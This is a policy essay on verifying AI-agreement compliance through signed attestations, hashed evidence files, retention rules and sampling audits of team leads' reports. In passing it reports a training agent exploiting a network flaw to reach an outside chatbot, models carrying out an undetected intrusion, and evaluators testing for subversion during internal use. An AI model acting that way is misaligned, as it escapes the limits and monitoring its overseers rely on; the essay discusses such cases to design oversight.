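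That would still leave out the time people take to decide. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. An attestation about the 35 seconds could be true and still omit nearly all of the delay. Control Room may also miss an undeclared run that trains a model on existing text without having it generate anything, so the compute chief would still need the scheduler log.

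The safety reviews would support a weaker claim. According to the Japanese summary, an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject the group's recommendations. A signer could therefore truthfully attest that a review took place before staff began using a model, even if the group had advised against that use. The attestation should state who reviewed the model, what they recommended and whether anybody overruled them.

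The summary gives no score that a model must reach to advance, no deadline for acting on an alert and no individual who would sign for a review. Employees who use OpenAI's coding tool must generally let an automated reviewer check risky actions, but the summary doesn't list the exceptions. OpenAI discloses safeguard failures where possible and appropriate, which also leaves room for discretion. An attestation that "we followed our framework" would be ambiguous too, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal duties, warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The attestation would have to name the document and the version.

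OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. Ideally, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, these documents would be safety cases, meaning "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the framework in September 2026. For now, a signer could attest that a document existed on a given date and that named people had reviewed it, but not that it met the standard for a safety case, because that standard is unfinished.

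### Separating counts from judgments

Coglianese and Lazer's argument suggests using two kinds of AI attestation. Signers would attest to outcomes for things they can count, such as training runs, chips and transfers of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). For judgments, such as whether a safety evaluation was adequate, they would attest to the process they followed and disclose the results.

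Training runs fit this division between outcome and process statements well once the agreement defines how to add up related jobs. Chips fit too, since an inspector can compare serial numbers with an inventory. Model weights are harder because copying them leaves the original in place, so an inventory count won't reveal the copy. The signer can find out which transfers the company authorized, but a skilled thief may leave no trace. An outcome statement should therefore cover authorized transfers, and a process statement should cover the defenses against theft and the results of testing them.

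A better criterion than "countable" is thus whether the event would leave a record from which two people, working separately, would get the same answer. Much of a safety evaluation meets this criterion, including which tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, when, and with what scores. The two people may still disagree about whether the tests were enough, and a signer who had to declare them "adequate" without qualification would either refuse or treat the word as meaningless.

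In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will test four claims, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". This claim is a borderline case because any count of attempts depends on what people regard as subversion and on what the monitoring caught. Until assessors agree on a definition, the developer should disclose the suspicious episodes and how reviewers classified them.

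The same arrangement shows how an outsider can press a company to attest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on employee discussions and attestation. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, Apollo cannot publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The verifier of an AI agreement should have at least that right. It would also need good access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the assessors' access much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

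### Could developers turn disputed facts into judgments?

Suppose the August run altered an existing model in an unusual way. The developer's lawyers might argue that only experts can decide whether this counts as training. The compute chief would then truthfully attest that a classification committee met and considered the job, and the outcome statement would no longer cover the undeclared run.

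The Volcker and Glencore certifications suggest that much of this weakening may happen before anybody signs. Critics had expected a stricter Volcker attestation, and the phrase "functioning effectively" appeared in Polite's speech but not in the Glencore statements. Developers and the states that host them will have the same opportunity to weaken the wording of attestations while negotiating an AI agreement.

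The agreement could specify which matters need an outcome statement instead of leaving that choice to the signer. A disputed job would count as a training run until the verifier ruled otherwise. The developer could still dispute that classification, but would have to declare the job first.

Compulsory disclosure also makes relabeling less useful. If the committee considered 14 jobs above 10^22 FLOP and decided that five were not training, the process statement would list all 14, with their sizes and the reasons for each decision. A verifier that saw five exclusions in one quarter would know which jobs to check. Developers will object that the list reveals their research plans, but inspectors could read it on site.

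The boundary between process and outcome statements should also move as measurement improves. The verifier could give two assessors the same 50 cases each year. If they independently agreed on at least 48, the subject would move to the outcome statements. None of this helps if the states negotiate a weak list, so the list deserves at least as much attention as the wording of the attestation.

### Paired draft sentences

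The agreement would first fix the relationship between the two kinds of statement:

> A signer must not replace an outcome statement with a process statement. A signer who cannot establish part of an outcome must list that part and explain why. Process statements must cover the whole quarter and include all test results, even those that revealed problems the developer has since fixed.

The signer would then complete both statements in each row, with invented figures here in brackets:

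| Subject | Outcome statement | Process statement |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | "No training run above 10^22 FLOP took place on computing that the developer owned or rented, except for declared runs and those listed below." | "The scheduler's gate was on at every cluster all quarter, except for the hours listed below. Testers tried to get [40] undeclared runs past it, including [10] split into smaller jobs. It blocked [37]." |
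| Chips | "On [September 30], every AI chip that the developer owned or rented was at a declared site, except for those listed below." | "People who do not manage the chips looked for [1,000] randomly chosen chips from the inventory and found [998]." |
| Weights | "The developer did not send or authorize anyone to send a covered model's weights outside the declared sites, except for the transfers listed below." | "The developer monitored outgoing traffic at every site that held the weights. Testers tried to remove [20] dummy files, and staff detected [18] of the attempts." |
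| Safety evaluation | "The developer ran every test in the plan dated [June 3] before staff began using the model on [August 12]. The attached results include every failed, repeated or abandoned test." | "[Named reviewers] examined the results and judged the safeguards adequate for staff use. Their reasons, all written objections and any decision to overrule a reviewer are attached." |

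## Keeping evidence of what the signer asked and saw

The agreement needs an evidence file, a retained record of what the signer asked, was told and reviewed. A compute chief's statement that "I questioned all 60 team leads" is easy to check in October, but two years later the chief and half of the leads may have left, and nobody will remember who answered what. An investigator can use the file to establish whether the chief skipped an inquiry, and it may be an honest chief's only defense.

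### What an investigator needs to reconstruct

American auditors must keep files that let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded (Federal Register, 2004). The files must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. This standard would suit the compute chief too. An experienced outsider should be able to retrace the chief's work from October 1 to October 20 without interviewing anybody.

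| Item in the file | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The question as sent, with recipients and times | Whether the chief asked everybody, and asked the right thing |
| Every answer in its original form, and every reminder | Who answered, who stayed silent, and how the chief dealt with silence |
| The search results, with the search terms and the time the chief opened them | What the chief saw, even if somebody later changed the log |
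| Notes of doubts, including doubts raised in conversation | Whether the chief followed up warning signs |
| Drafts of the attestation | Who added or removed an exception, and when |
| The chief's reasons for signing | Why the remaining doubts seemed acceptable |

The drafts matter because the final text may not show that someone pressured the signer to change it. Suppose the draft of October 17 lists an unexplained job of 3 × 10^22 FLOP and the signed version doesn't. Perhaps somebody found the job's declaration number, or perhaps a superior told the chief to drop the exception. The investigator needs the messages sent between the two versions to find out which happened.

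### Evidence about the chief and evidence about the runs

Most of this file concerns the chief's diligence. Evidence about the training itself is in job logs, training data and saved copies of models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data center could keep a registry of what its chips did, and use it to show a verifier that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. None of this evidence would show whether the chief ever opened the registry.

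Suppose a whistleblower reports in March that team 37 did an undeclared run in August, and the logs confirm it. The attestation was incorrect, and the evidence file helps show who is to blame. If the lead's answer and the chief's search results both omit the run, somebody probably deceived the chief. If the search results list it, the chief should have noticed it. If the file contains no question to team 37, the chief skipped a required inquiry.

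The file is much weaker evidence that no run took place, since one of the leads may have lied.

### How long to keep each kind

Existing rules mostly require keeping records for five to ten years. Banks must keep the records behind New York's Part 504 certification for five years. American auditors must keep theirs for at least seven under *AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain documentation for ten years but sets a minimum of only six months for logs, according to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026).

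Six months would be too short for an AI agreement, since Anthropic did not find its models' January intrusion until August. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might store some sensitive data, such as users' prompts, for only a few days if nobody finds a discrepancy. That is reasonable for medical questions typed into a chatbot, but developers should keep job logs for several years because they contain much less personal information.

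The evidence file should be kept for as long as anyone can bring charges over the attestation. Otherwise, a signer might be accused in the eighth year, after the emails that would clear them were lost in the seventh.

### The American defense department's CMMC rules

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether American defense contractors protect sensitive government information. It is a useful model because it combines a yearly statement by a senior person with rules on keeping and hashing evidence. The rule that put it into defense contracts took effect on November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

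The rule in the eCFR requires an "Affirming Official" to attest, after every assessment and annually thereafter, that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of" all applicable security requirements. The rule's description of this statement does not limit it to what the official knows.

The company must keep the evidence used in an assessment, which the rule calls artifacts, for six years from the date of its CMMC status. This applies to Level 2, the middle level of the program, whether the company assesses itself or hires an outside assessor, and to Level 3, where the Defense Department does the assessing. *DoD Issues the Final Rule for the CMMC Program*, a bulletin from the law firm Taft, reports that the Defense Department chose six years on advice from the Justice Department.

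Only outside assessments require hashing, a way of fingerprinting files. DoD's *CMMC Hashing Guide* (2025) explains that artifacts may be proprietary, so the assessors leave them with the company and take only the fingerprints. After a self-assessment, outsiders may not have a fingerprint, so the company could rewrite an artifact with less risk of being caught.

A larger gap is that these rules cover evidence for the assessment but not for the yearly statement. Suppose a company passes an outside assessment in January 2026. The next one is due three years later, but the official must sign again in January 2027 and January 2028. The affirmation rule does not require a record of what the official checked before those signatures. Yet under the contracting rules in *Subpart 204.75*, a status counts as current only if compliance has not changed since the status date, so the official's knowledge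 of recent changes is what matters. The six-year retention period also runs from the status date, so the company may discard the artifacts in January 2032, four years after the 2028 signature. An AI agreement should require a new file for every attestation and count the retention period from the date of signature.

CMMC assessors also reject drafts and working papers as evidence. That makes sense for checking whether a security policy is in force, but drafts are some of the best evidence of how somebody reached a decision.

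### What a cryptographic hash is

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, the method that the CMMC tool uses, always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. A tiny change in the file produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work backward from a hash to a file except by guessing. A verifier who holds only the hash can therefore check years later whether a file is the original, without seeing the file until then.

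*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) applies this to arms control. North Korea could hand over the hash of a complete list of its nuclear sites, then reveal the sites one at a time as negotiations progressed. American negotiators would know that the list had not changed, and North Korea would not have given them a list of targets. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) proposes a related scheme in which a state periodically shows that some of its missile silos are empty.

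### Lodging the compute chief's file

The same procedure would work for a quarterly attestation:

1. On October 19, the verifier sends the chief a random number to include in the file. This proves that the company did not calculate the final hash any earlier.
2. The chief's staff add a different, secret random number to each item and hash the item. Without this number, the verifier could hash a likely answer, such as "My team did no training," and look for a match.
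3. They list all the hashes, add the verifier's number and the previous quarter's final hash, and hash the list. Including the previous hash links the quarters, so the company cannot replace an old file without breaking the chain.
4. On October 20, the chief signs the attestation, which contains the final hash, and sends it to the verifier.
5. If the verifier later challenges team 37's answer, the developer produces the list, that answer and its secret number. The verifier recalculates both hashes and compares them. The other 59 answers stay sealed.

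A simple list is enough for 60 answers but clumsy for several hundred thousand job records. Philippe and colleagues instead combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. With 500,000 jobs, the developer could prove that one job was in the log by revealing its record and 19 hashes.

The CMMC guide warns that SharePoint, a common file-storage system, may alter a file's metadata and so change its hash. The developer should therefore keep the file in a sealed archive, and the verifier should investigate a mismatch rather than treat it as proof of tampering. Hash methods can also become insecure over time. Researchers eventually produced two different PDFs with the same hash under an older method, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several methods, so that the result stays secure if at least one of them does.

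### What the hash proves

If the hashes match, the file the developer produced is the one it had on October 20. Comparing them would expose a chief who added a backdated email in December after realizing that team 37 had never received the question, but not one who forged the email on October 19.

The CMMC guide accidentally illustrates how little a hash reveals about a file's contents. Its example lists a policy document, a network diagram and a security plan, all with the same hash. That value, which begins E3B0C442, is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The example presumably uses blank placeholders, but a real company could lodge the same three hashes and later prove that its files had not changed, even though they were empty.

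Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to check whether a declaration is true and complete. For the compute chief's file, the team leads could do part of this work. If each lead receives the list of hashes and the secret number for their own answer, they can check that the developer lodged what they wrote. This would catch a chief who rewrote an awkward answer, but it would not detect a lie in the lead's original answer. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which the verifier uses a hash to confirm that the claims shown to an employee match those made elsewhere.

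The hash also does not keep the file available. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a system for rechecking AI computations in which a challenger cannot run the check without all four stored items, including the rules for judging the result. If an item is missing, the challenger cannot tell whether the cause is a refusal, a network failure or the challenger's own mistake. An AI agreement therefore has to set a deadline for producing the file and specify what happens if nobody meets it.

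### Checking training records without revealing them

Researchers have proposed similar commitments for the training itself. In *SciCheck* (2026), a developer divides a training run into segments and commits to hashes of the model's state at each stage. After the developer has committed, a random draw determines which segments the verifier will rerun. The developer can delete the others, which saves a lot of storage.

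Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the model at every update and occasionally replay an update. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But the fast version assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, which is a strong assumption if a government is helping the developer.

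Both methods check declared runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes detecting undeclared runs by having chips occasionally record a hash of the model in their memory. The developer would have to match each hash to a training record, and a hash from a secret run would have no match. Smaller runs would require more inspections. For a developer with 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with 90% probability would take about 24,300 chip inspections a year. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take roughly 30 times as many.

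*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data center. The operator would store the data and, when challenged, send it to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier. With 3,200 random challenges, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records, but only about a 27% chance if the operator misreported 0.01%. Processors designed to be tamper-proof could also keep records of training, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says they still need research before they could withstand a determined adversary.

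The developer should lodge hashes of its job logs every quarter, even though these methods are least reliable for small runs. Doing so costs almost nothing, and better methods may later reveal something in the logs.

### Conversations, polished files and lawyers

The director's remark about a big weekend job will leave no trace unless somebody writes it down. The agreement could give the chief one working day to note any conversation that contains a specific sign of an undeclared run, recording the date, the speaker and the job. If the director later describes the remark to an interviewer and the file contains no note, the chief will have to explain why. The chief and the speaker can still defeat this rule if they agree to keep quiet.

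Signers may also write the file to impress whoever reads it. An email asking team 37 for a missing job number would be useful, but a ten-page memo about how seriously the compute chief took the process would be nearly worthless. The file should therefore consist mainly of original messages, with at most a page for the chief's reasons. The chief should get no extra days after signing to assemble it, because the hash has to be ready at signing and any later material can go in a dated supplement. For comparison, the American audit board decided to cut the time for assembling a final audit file from 45 days to 14, according to the Federal Register (2024).

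A cautious company might send every awkward question through its lawyers and then claim legal privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. The agreement should state that an email stays in the file even if a lawyer was copied on it. The signer could still get private advice on whether to sign, but should have to disclose that advice if they cite it to defend their signature.

Trade secrets are easier to protect because the verifier can open one item at a time. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors read device logs on site under the facility owner's supervision, and inspectors could read sensitive parts of the evidence file the same way.

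### Do records make people less candid?

A team lead who knows that investigators may read an answer seven years later might leave out a worry. Suppose this lowers from 70% to 50% the chance that a worried lead speaks up when asked directly. The chief would then miss half of such worries instead of 30%, but 50% is still about twice the 24% that reached the chief through four conversations in the earlier example. On these invented numbers, asking in writing and keeping the answers is worthwhile.

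The required question should limit the loss because it calls for facts instead of suspicions. "Job 4471 used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and I can't find its declaration number" is more useful than "I have a bad feeling about team 37", and its author is less likely to regret writing it.

The agreement could also bar anyone from using a lead's truthful answer as evidence against that lead, with no protection for leads who lied. Admitting to an undeclared run would not excuse it, because the verifier could still prove the run from the job logs.

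This protection could not cover the chief's own notes, because a note of the director's remark may be the only proof that the chief ignored it. That gives the chief a motive to write nothing. The chief also has reasons to write the note, since a note followed by an investigation or a listed exception would show that the chief had obeyed the rules, and omitting a required note would itself be a breach. Even so, a chief who intends to ignore the remark will probably not record it.

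### Who should hold the file?

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Trade secrets stay inside the company | The developer may delete the file or delay producing it |
| The developer's government | The file survives if the developer collapses or acts in bad faith | The government may destroy the file to hide its own role |
| A neutral depository abroad | Neither the developer nor its government can easily destroy the file | One theft could expose many developers' files |
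| Split custody, with an encrypted copy at the depository and the key elsewhere | A thief who breaks into the depository cannot read the files | People may lose or withhold their parts of the key |

Split custody seems best for the evidence file. The developer, the signer and the verifier could each hold one part of the key, with any two parts enough to open the file. Normally the developer and verifier would open it together. If the developer refused, the signer and verifier could open it instead, which would also protect a former chief whose old employer wanted to blame them.

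A government could still order both the developer and the signer to withhold their parts, but it could not destroy the copy abroad, and the verifier would see two refusals. Some states will not let a private citizen open company records for a foreign body. They may insist on holding a part that every opening requires, which would give them a veto. The agreement would then have to rely on the consequences of refusing.

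Those consequences should fall mainly on the developer and its state. Presuming a violation is fair when a developer deletes its own file, but a chief whose government seized the file may have done nothing wrong.

Job logs and training data are too large and sensitive to send abroad every quarter. Baker and colleagues suggest that sensitive data could stay encrypted in its owner's country, and the same arrangement would work for these records if the verifier held their hashes.

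### Draft retention clause

> For each attestation or refusal, the developer must keep a file containing, in original form and with dates: (1) the questions, their recipients and all reminders; (2) all answers and a list of people who did not answer; (3) the search terms, the results and the time the signer opened them; (4) the signer's notes of doubts, including a note, made within one working day, of any conversation that contained a specific sign of an undeclared run; (5) every draft of the attestation that the signer exchanged with anyone; and (6) the signer's reasons for signing or refusing. The signer must include the file's final hash in the attestation or refusal and give everyone who answered the means to check their own answer. Nobody may change the file afterward, but the developer may add a dated supplement with its own hash. On the signing date, the developer must send an encrypted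 copy to the depository. The developer, the signer and the verifier each hold one part of the key, and any two parts open the copy. The developer must also send the verifier a hash of the quarter's job logs. The developer and the depository must keep the file for seven years after the signing date, or until nobody can face charges over the attestation, whichever is later. The developer must keep the job logs for at least three years and must not delete anything relevant to an open investigation. It must produce any item within five working days of a challenge, and may require inspectors to read trade secrets on site. Involving a lawyer does not make items (1) to (5) privileged. Legal advice on whether to sign stays confidential unless the signer relies on it as a defense. Nobody may use a recipient's truthful answer as evidence against that recipient. If an item is missing, the verifier may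 presume that it would have contradicted the attestation, unless the developer shows that the loss was not its fault. A missing item alone does not prove that the signer committed an offense.

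## Auditing the people whose statements the signer relies on

The evidence file can prove what the team leads told the compute chief, but not that it was true. Before relying on a team lead's answer, the chief needs someone to check it against evidence other than the lead's word.

Many American chief executives also rely on sub-certifiers, collecting signed statements from the managers below them before certifying the company's accounts. This works well if signing makes managers check more carefully, but badly if each signs because the one below has signed and nobody checks the underlying records.

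### How layers of signatures lose information

Suppose a team lead's warning about an undeclared August job has to pass through three managers to reach the compute chief. Even if each manager has a 0.8 probability of passing on bad news, instead of the 0.7 assumed earlier, the chance that the warning reaches the chief is only 0.8³, or about 51%.

Signatures don't necessarily help. A manager who has heard a rumor and signs "My teams report no undeclared runs" gives an assurance that leaves out their doubt. Halabi describes how this can happen without anybody lying. People tend to interpret ambiguous news to fit what they already believe, and managers resist signs that their own decisions were wrong. When one member of a team raises something troubling, the stress can make the others more eager to explain it away.

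Adding signers can also reduce checking. If a chief who signs alone checks the log 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that nobody checks it. If four people sign and each checks only 40% of the time, because each thinks the other three have probably looked, the chance that nobody checks is 0.6⁴, or 13%. It could be as high as 60% if all four skip the log for the same reason, such as a shared deadline.

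The easiest remedy is to remove layers of reporting. The required questions already go directly to the team leads, so managers should sign only for what they did or saw themselves, such as approving a job. A manager's statement that the leads reported no problems adds nothing to the leads' own answers.

### Experiments on sub-certification

Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, tested whether employees respond differently to a superior's fraud when the superior has signed a statement that there was none. They also varied whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its reports with the regulator. When the superior had signed, participants felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud and were less willing to report it, but the timing of the discovery made no difference.

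Lowe and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and real employees with jobs to lose may act differently. Still, the result suggests a risk when the compute chief collects the team lead's signature. An engineer who helped with the August run could contradict a false answer from the lead, but might stay silent because the lead, having signed, seems responsible for it. An audit should therefore include people who did not sign.

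Vance (2010), in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, studied how hard subordinates worked to make an accounting estimate accurate. Those on good terms with their manager generally worked harder than those on poor terms. But when the manager required sub-certification, those on good terms worked less hard and those on poor terms worked harder. Perhaps trusted people feel insulted when asked to sign. If so, their effort might fall less when an international agreement requires everyone to sign and the manager has no say in it.

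Both experiments are about accounting, and neither tests whether sub-certification makes the final report more accurate. But they give reason to doubt that requiring more signatures always makes people more careful.

### When a Qualified Person may rely on others

European Union medicines rules specify when a signer may rely on other people. A specialist called a Qualified Person must certify every batch of medicine before a company can sell it. The ingredients, manufacturing and testing may involve several companies and countries, so the Qualified Person cannot watch every step.

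The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which took effect in April 2016, requires the Qualified Person to personally make sure that the manufacturing license permits the certification, that the company has met any additional national requirements, and that a register records the certification. Trained staff or third parties may carry out another 21 tasks, such as checking that the batch records are complete, but the Qualified Person should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

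Several conditions make that phrase more specific. The Qualified Person must have a document showing the whole supply chain, including subcontractors for critical steps. The sites that make and test the medicine must have been audited, and the reports must be available. If an outside firm did an audit, somebody must assess and approve its report in writing. Qualified Persons at different sites may share responsibility only under a formal agreement, which must also specify who assesses the impact of any deviation from the approved process.

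The most useful condition for an AI agreement concerns samples. A company may take its test samples at a factory outside the EU, instead of after the batch arrives, if it audits the factory, shows that the samples represent the imported batch, and keeps testing some samples at random after import. Similarly, the compute chief could rely on team leads' answers if auditors rebuilt a random selection of them from the job logs every quarter.

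The annex also allows for honest mistakes. A Qualified Person may certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the product meets its specifications and an investigation finds the impact negligible. Similarly, an audit that finds a 2% error in a reported FLOP figure should not prevent the chief from signing, unless the error hides a run above the threshold.

A batch of medicine stays at the factory or in quarantine until the Qualified Person certifies it. An AI developer has no batch to hold back, but it could suspend a team's access to large jobs until the lead answers the quarterly questions. The suspension could not undo a run that had already taken place in August, but it would make it inconvenient for the lead not to answer.

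A more serious limit of the comparison is that a laboratory can retest a tablet, but an undeclared run does not appear in the answers. Auditors have to look for it in records that the lead did not choose.

The annex has at least proved adaptable to other legal systems. *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* reports that PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, at first thought the annex too specific to the EU but later adapted it, renaming the signer the "Authorised Person".

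### What the FTC lets a certifying officer rely on

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is much less specific. In April 2019, it said its data-security settlements would require a senior officer to certify compliance every year, according to MLex (2019), a regulatory news service. For example, the order in the FTC's *In the Matter of LightYear Dealer Technologies, LLC*, which concerns a company that sells software to car dealers, requires the officer to base the certification on personal knowledge, either the officer's own or that of "subject matter experts" on whom the officer "reasonably relies".

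The FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.*, a June 2026 final order against an education software company, contains nearly the same sentence. Neither order requires the officer to name the experts, say what each one knows or explain why relying on them was reasonable. A compute chief could satisfy similar wording by citing three unnamed directors, and the verifier would not know whom to question.

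An older version of the EU annex, the European Commission's *Annex to the Guide to Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products*, similarly let the Qualified Person rely on either personal knowledge or another Qualified Person's confirmation. But it called for documented confirmation that clearly identified what was being confirmed. An AI agreement should combine the two ideas by requiring the signer to name each expert and state what that expert knows first-hand.

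The FTC is stricter about the outside assessors who examine these companies' security every two years. The order against the car-dealer software company bars assessors from relying "solely" on management's attestations for any finding. The later Illuminate order uses "primarily" instead. An assessor who read 30 managers' statements and glanced at one log could arguably pass the earlier test but not the later one. The later wording would also suit the compute chief, because the agreement should prevent attestations that rest mainly on other attestations.

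### How many team leads to audit

Suppose three of the 60 leads gave false answers and auditors choose 20 of the 60 at random. The chance that the sample misses the first false answer is 40/60. If it does, the chance that it also misses the second is 39/59, and if it misses both, the chance that it misses the third is 38/58. Multiplying these gives a 28.9% chance of missing all three, so the sample has a 71.1% chance of including at least one false answer. With 10 audits, that chance is 42.7%.

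Auditors may not recognize a false answer even when it is in their sample. If they recognize each one only half the time, 20 audits succeed with probability 42.4%. The table also shows what happens if only one lead lied, as in the August run example.

| Answers audited | One false answer: sample includes it | One false answer: auditors recognize it | Three false answers: sample includes at least one | Three false answers: auditors recognize at least one |
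|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 42.7% | 23.1% |
| 20 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 71.1% | 42.4% |
| 30 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 88.1% | 58.1% |
| 60 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 87.5% |

A single liar has a good chance of escaping detection in any one quarter. Even if three answers were false, auditors would have to examine 32 leads, more than half of the total, to have a 90% chance of checking at least one of the false answers.

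Better audits can substitute for more audits. Twenty audits that always recognized a false answer would succeed 71.1% of the time, about the same as 40 audits that recognized one half the time (70.6%). A developer with a fixed budget should therefore be wary of running many quick checks.

Recognizing half of false statements may already be an optimistic assumption. *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* cites a 2010 finding by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that only 10.5% of accounting frauds were detected by auditors. That figure can't go straight into the table because it doesn't measure how often auditors recognize a false statement when they examine one. But it is a reason to measure that rate instead of assuming it. To do so, the verifier could plant a few false answers, as in the test for summarizing systems, and correct them before the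 chief signs.

The verifier should also avoid giving a clean result too much weight. The earlier odds that a developer is complying were 9 to 1. If a violation would always involve three false answers, 20 clean audits would raise those odds to about 31 to 1 if the auditors never missed a lie, but only to about 16 to 1 if they missed half.

If auditors find one false answer, they should audit more people. One false answer in a random sample of 20 leads suggests roughly three among all 60. The auditors should then examine every lead under the same manager, and all 60 if they find another false answer.

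### Random or risk-based selection

Auditors will want to concentrate on teams that look risky, for example because they have many chips, answered late or reported a run just below the threshold. Suppose 15 of the 60 teams fit this description. The next table compares three ways of choosing 20 teams to audit, still assuming that three answers are false and that auditors recognize half of the false answers they see.

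| Teams audited | Two of the three false answers come from risky teams | None of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random from all 60 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| All 15 risky teams and 5 others at random | 76.4% | 15.9% |
| 10 risky teams and 10 others, each at random | 60.8% | 30.0% |

Auditing every risky team works very well if the auditors are right about where the risk is. But a lead who knows the criteria can avoid meeting them, perhaps by answering early and borrowing another team's chips, and would then be less likely to be audited than under a purely random draw. Splitting the audits equally between risky teams and a random draw gives up some of the benefit of targeting but limits how much a lead can gain by avoiding the criteria, which seems sensible when violators can plan ahead.

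The verifier should randomly choose which leads to audit after all the answers are in. If leads knew by October 1 who would be audited, only those leads would need to be careful. The draw should also include leads who were audited last quarter, because otherwise those leads would know they would not be audited.

### Tracing a statement and interviewing its author

Suppose the lead of team 37 reported a largest run of 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run of that size would take about 1,600 H100-hours. If the job log shows 4,000, the real total may be closer to 1.5 × 10^22, which is above the threshold. But the job may have run inefficiently, so the lead should have a chance to explain.

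The auditor then does the reverse, choosing jobs from the log and looking for them in the lead's answer. This test is more important, because leaving out a run is easier than inventing a plausible size for it. The auditor also repeats the chief's comparison of the log with a record that someone else keeps.

The auditor then interviews the lead without the lead's manager present. "Show me how you made this list" is a better request than "Is this list correct?", because a lead who copied last quarter's answer will have trouble showing how they made it. The auditor separately asks another engineer on the team about the same jobs. The Illuminate order lets FTC representatives interview anyone affiliated with the company who agrees, and lets that person bring a lawyer. An AI agreement should allow employees their own lawyers but keep the company's lawyers out, because an engineer is unlikely to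 contradict a boss in front of the company's lawyers.

The order also sets good requirements for the report. Assessors must identify the documents, samples and interviews they used, explain why this evidence was enough, and state how many hours each team member worked. A report of 20 thorough audits in 12 hours would be hard to believe. If each audit took one auditor two working days, five auditors could just about finish 20 between October 8 and October 20.

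### Letting employees check declarations in private

Some employees will not contradict their team lead even in a separate interview, because the company may find out. Baker and colleagues propose a way for employees to compare the developer's declarations with what they know without revealing trade secrets to the verifier.

The developer first loads the declared information, such as training code or the division of computing between projects, onto a personal computer. An employee then reads the parts relevant to their own work. One representative of the developer and one of the verifier supervise the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The verifier can be sure that the employee reviewed the information, and the developer can be sure that the verifier did not read it. The employee also knows that the developer cannot see the screen.

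For the August run, an engineer from team 37 would see the team's declared runs and tell the verifier in private whether any run was missing, without having to give technical details. A "yes" would not prove a violation, since the engineer might be mistaken or hold a grudge, but the verifier would then know which logs to open.

The developer might send impostors or people who know nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest checking identities against publications and social media, testing whether visitors know what their job requires, and comparing the number of staff with the usual number for such work. They also suggest giving everyone visits of equal length, so that a long conversation doesn't expose an informant. The method would still fail if everyone who knew about the run was loyal enough to lie.

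### Collusion and the auditor's independence

People who work closely together may protect each other even at their own expense. *Subordinates as the First Line of Defense against Biased Financial Reporting* describes an experiment in which managers wanted biased estimates from their subordinates. Subordinates who felt close to their manager biased their estimates more, even though the pay scheme made this costly for them. Those who saw the task as an ethical issue complied less, especially when the manager wanted a higher income figure.

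A friendly team with a respected lead may therefore still be unsafe. If the lead of team 37 and the engineer who runs the scheduler agreed to hide the August run, they could edit the log to match the lead's answer, and an auditor who compared only those two would find nothing wrong. They would find it harder to deceive an auditor who checked a record kept outside the company, or who interviewed them separately, so that they had to invent matching details about a job that supposedly never took place.

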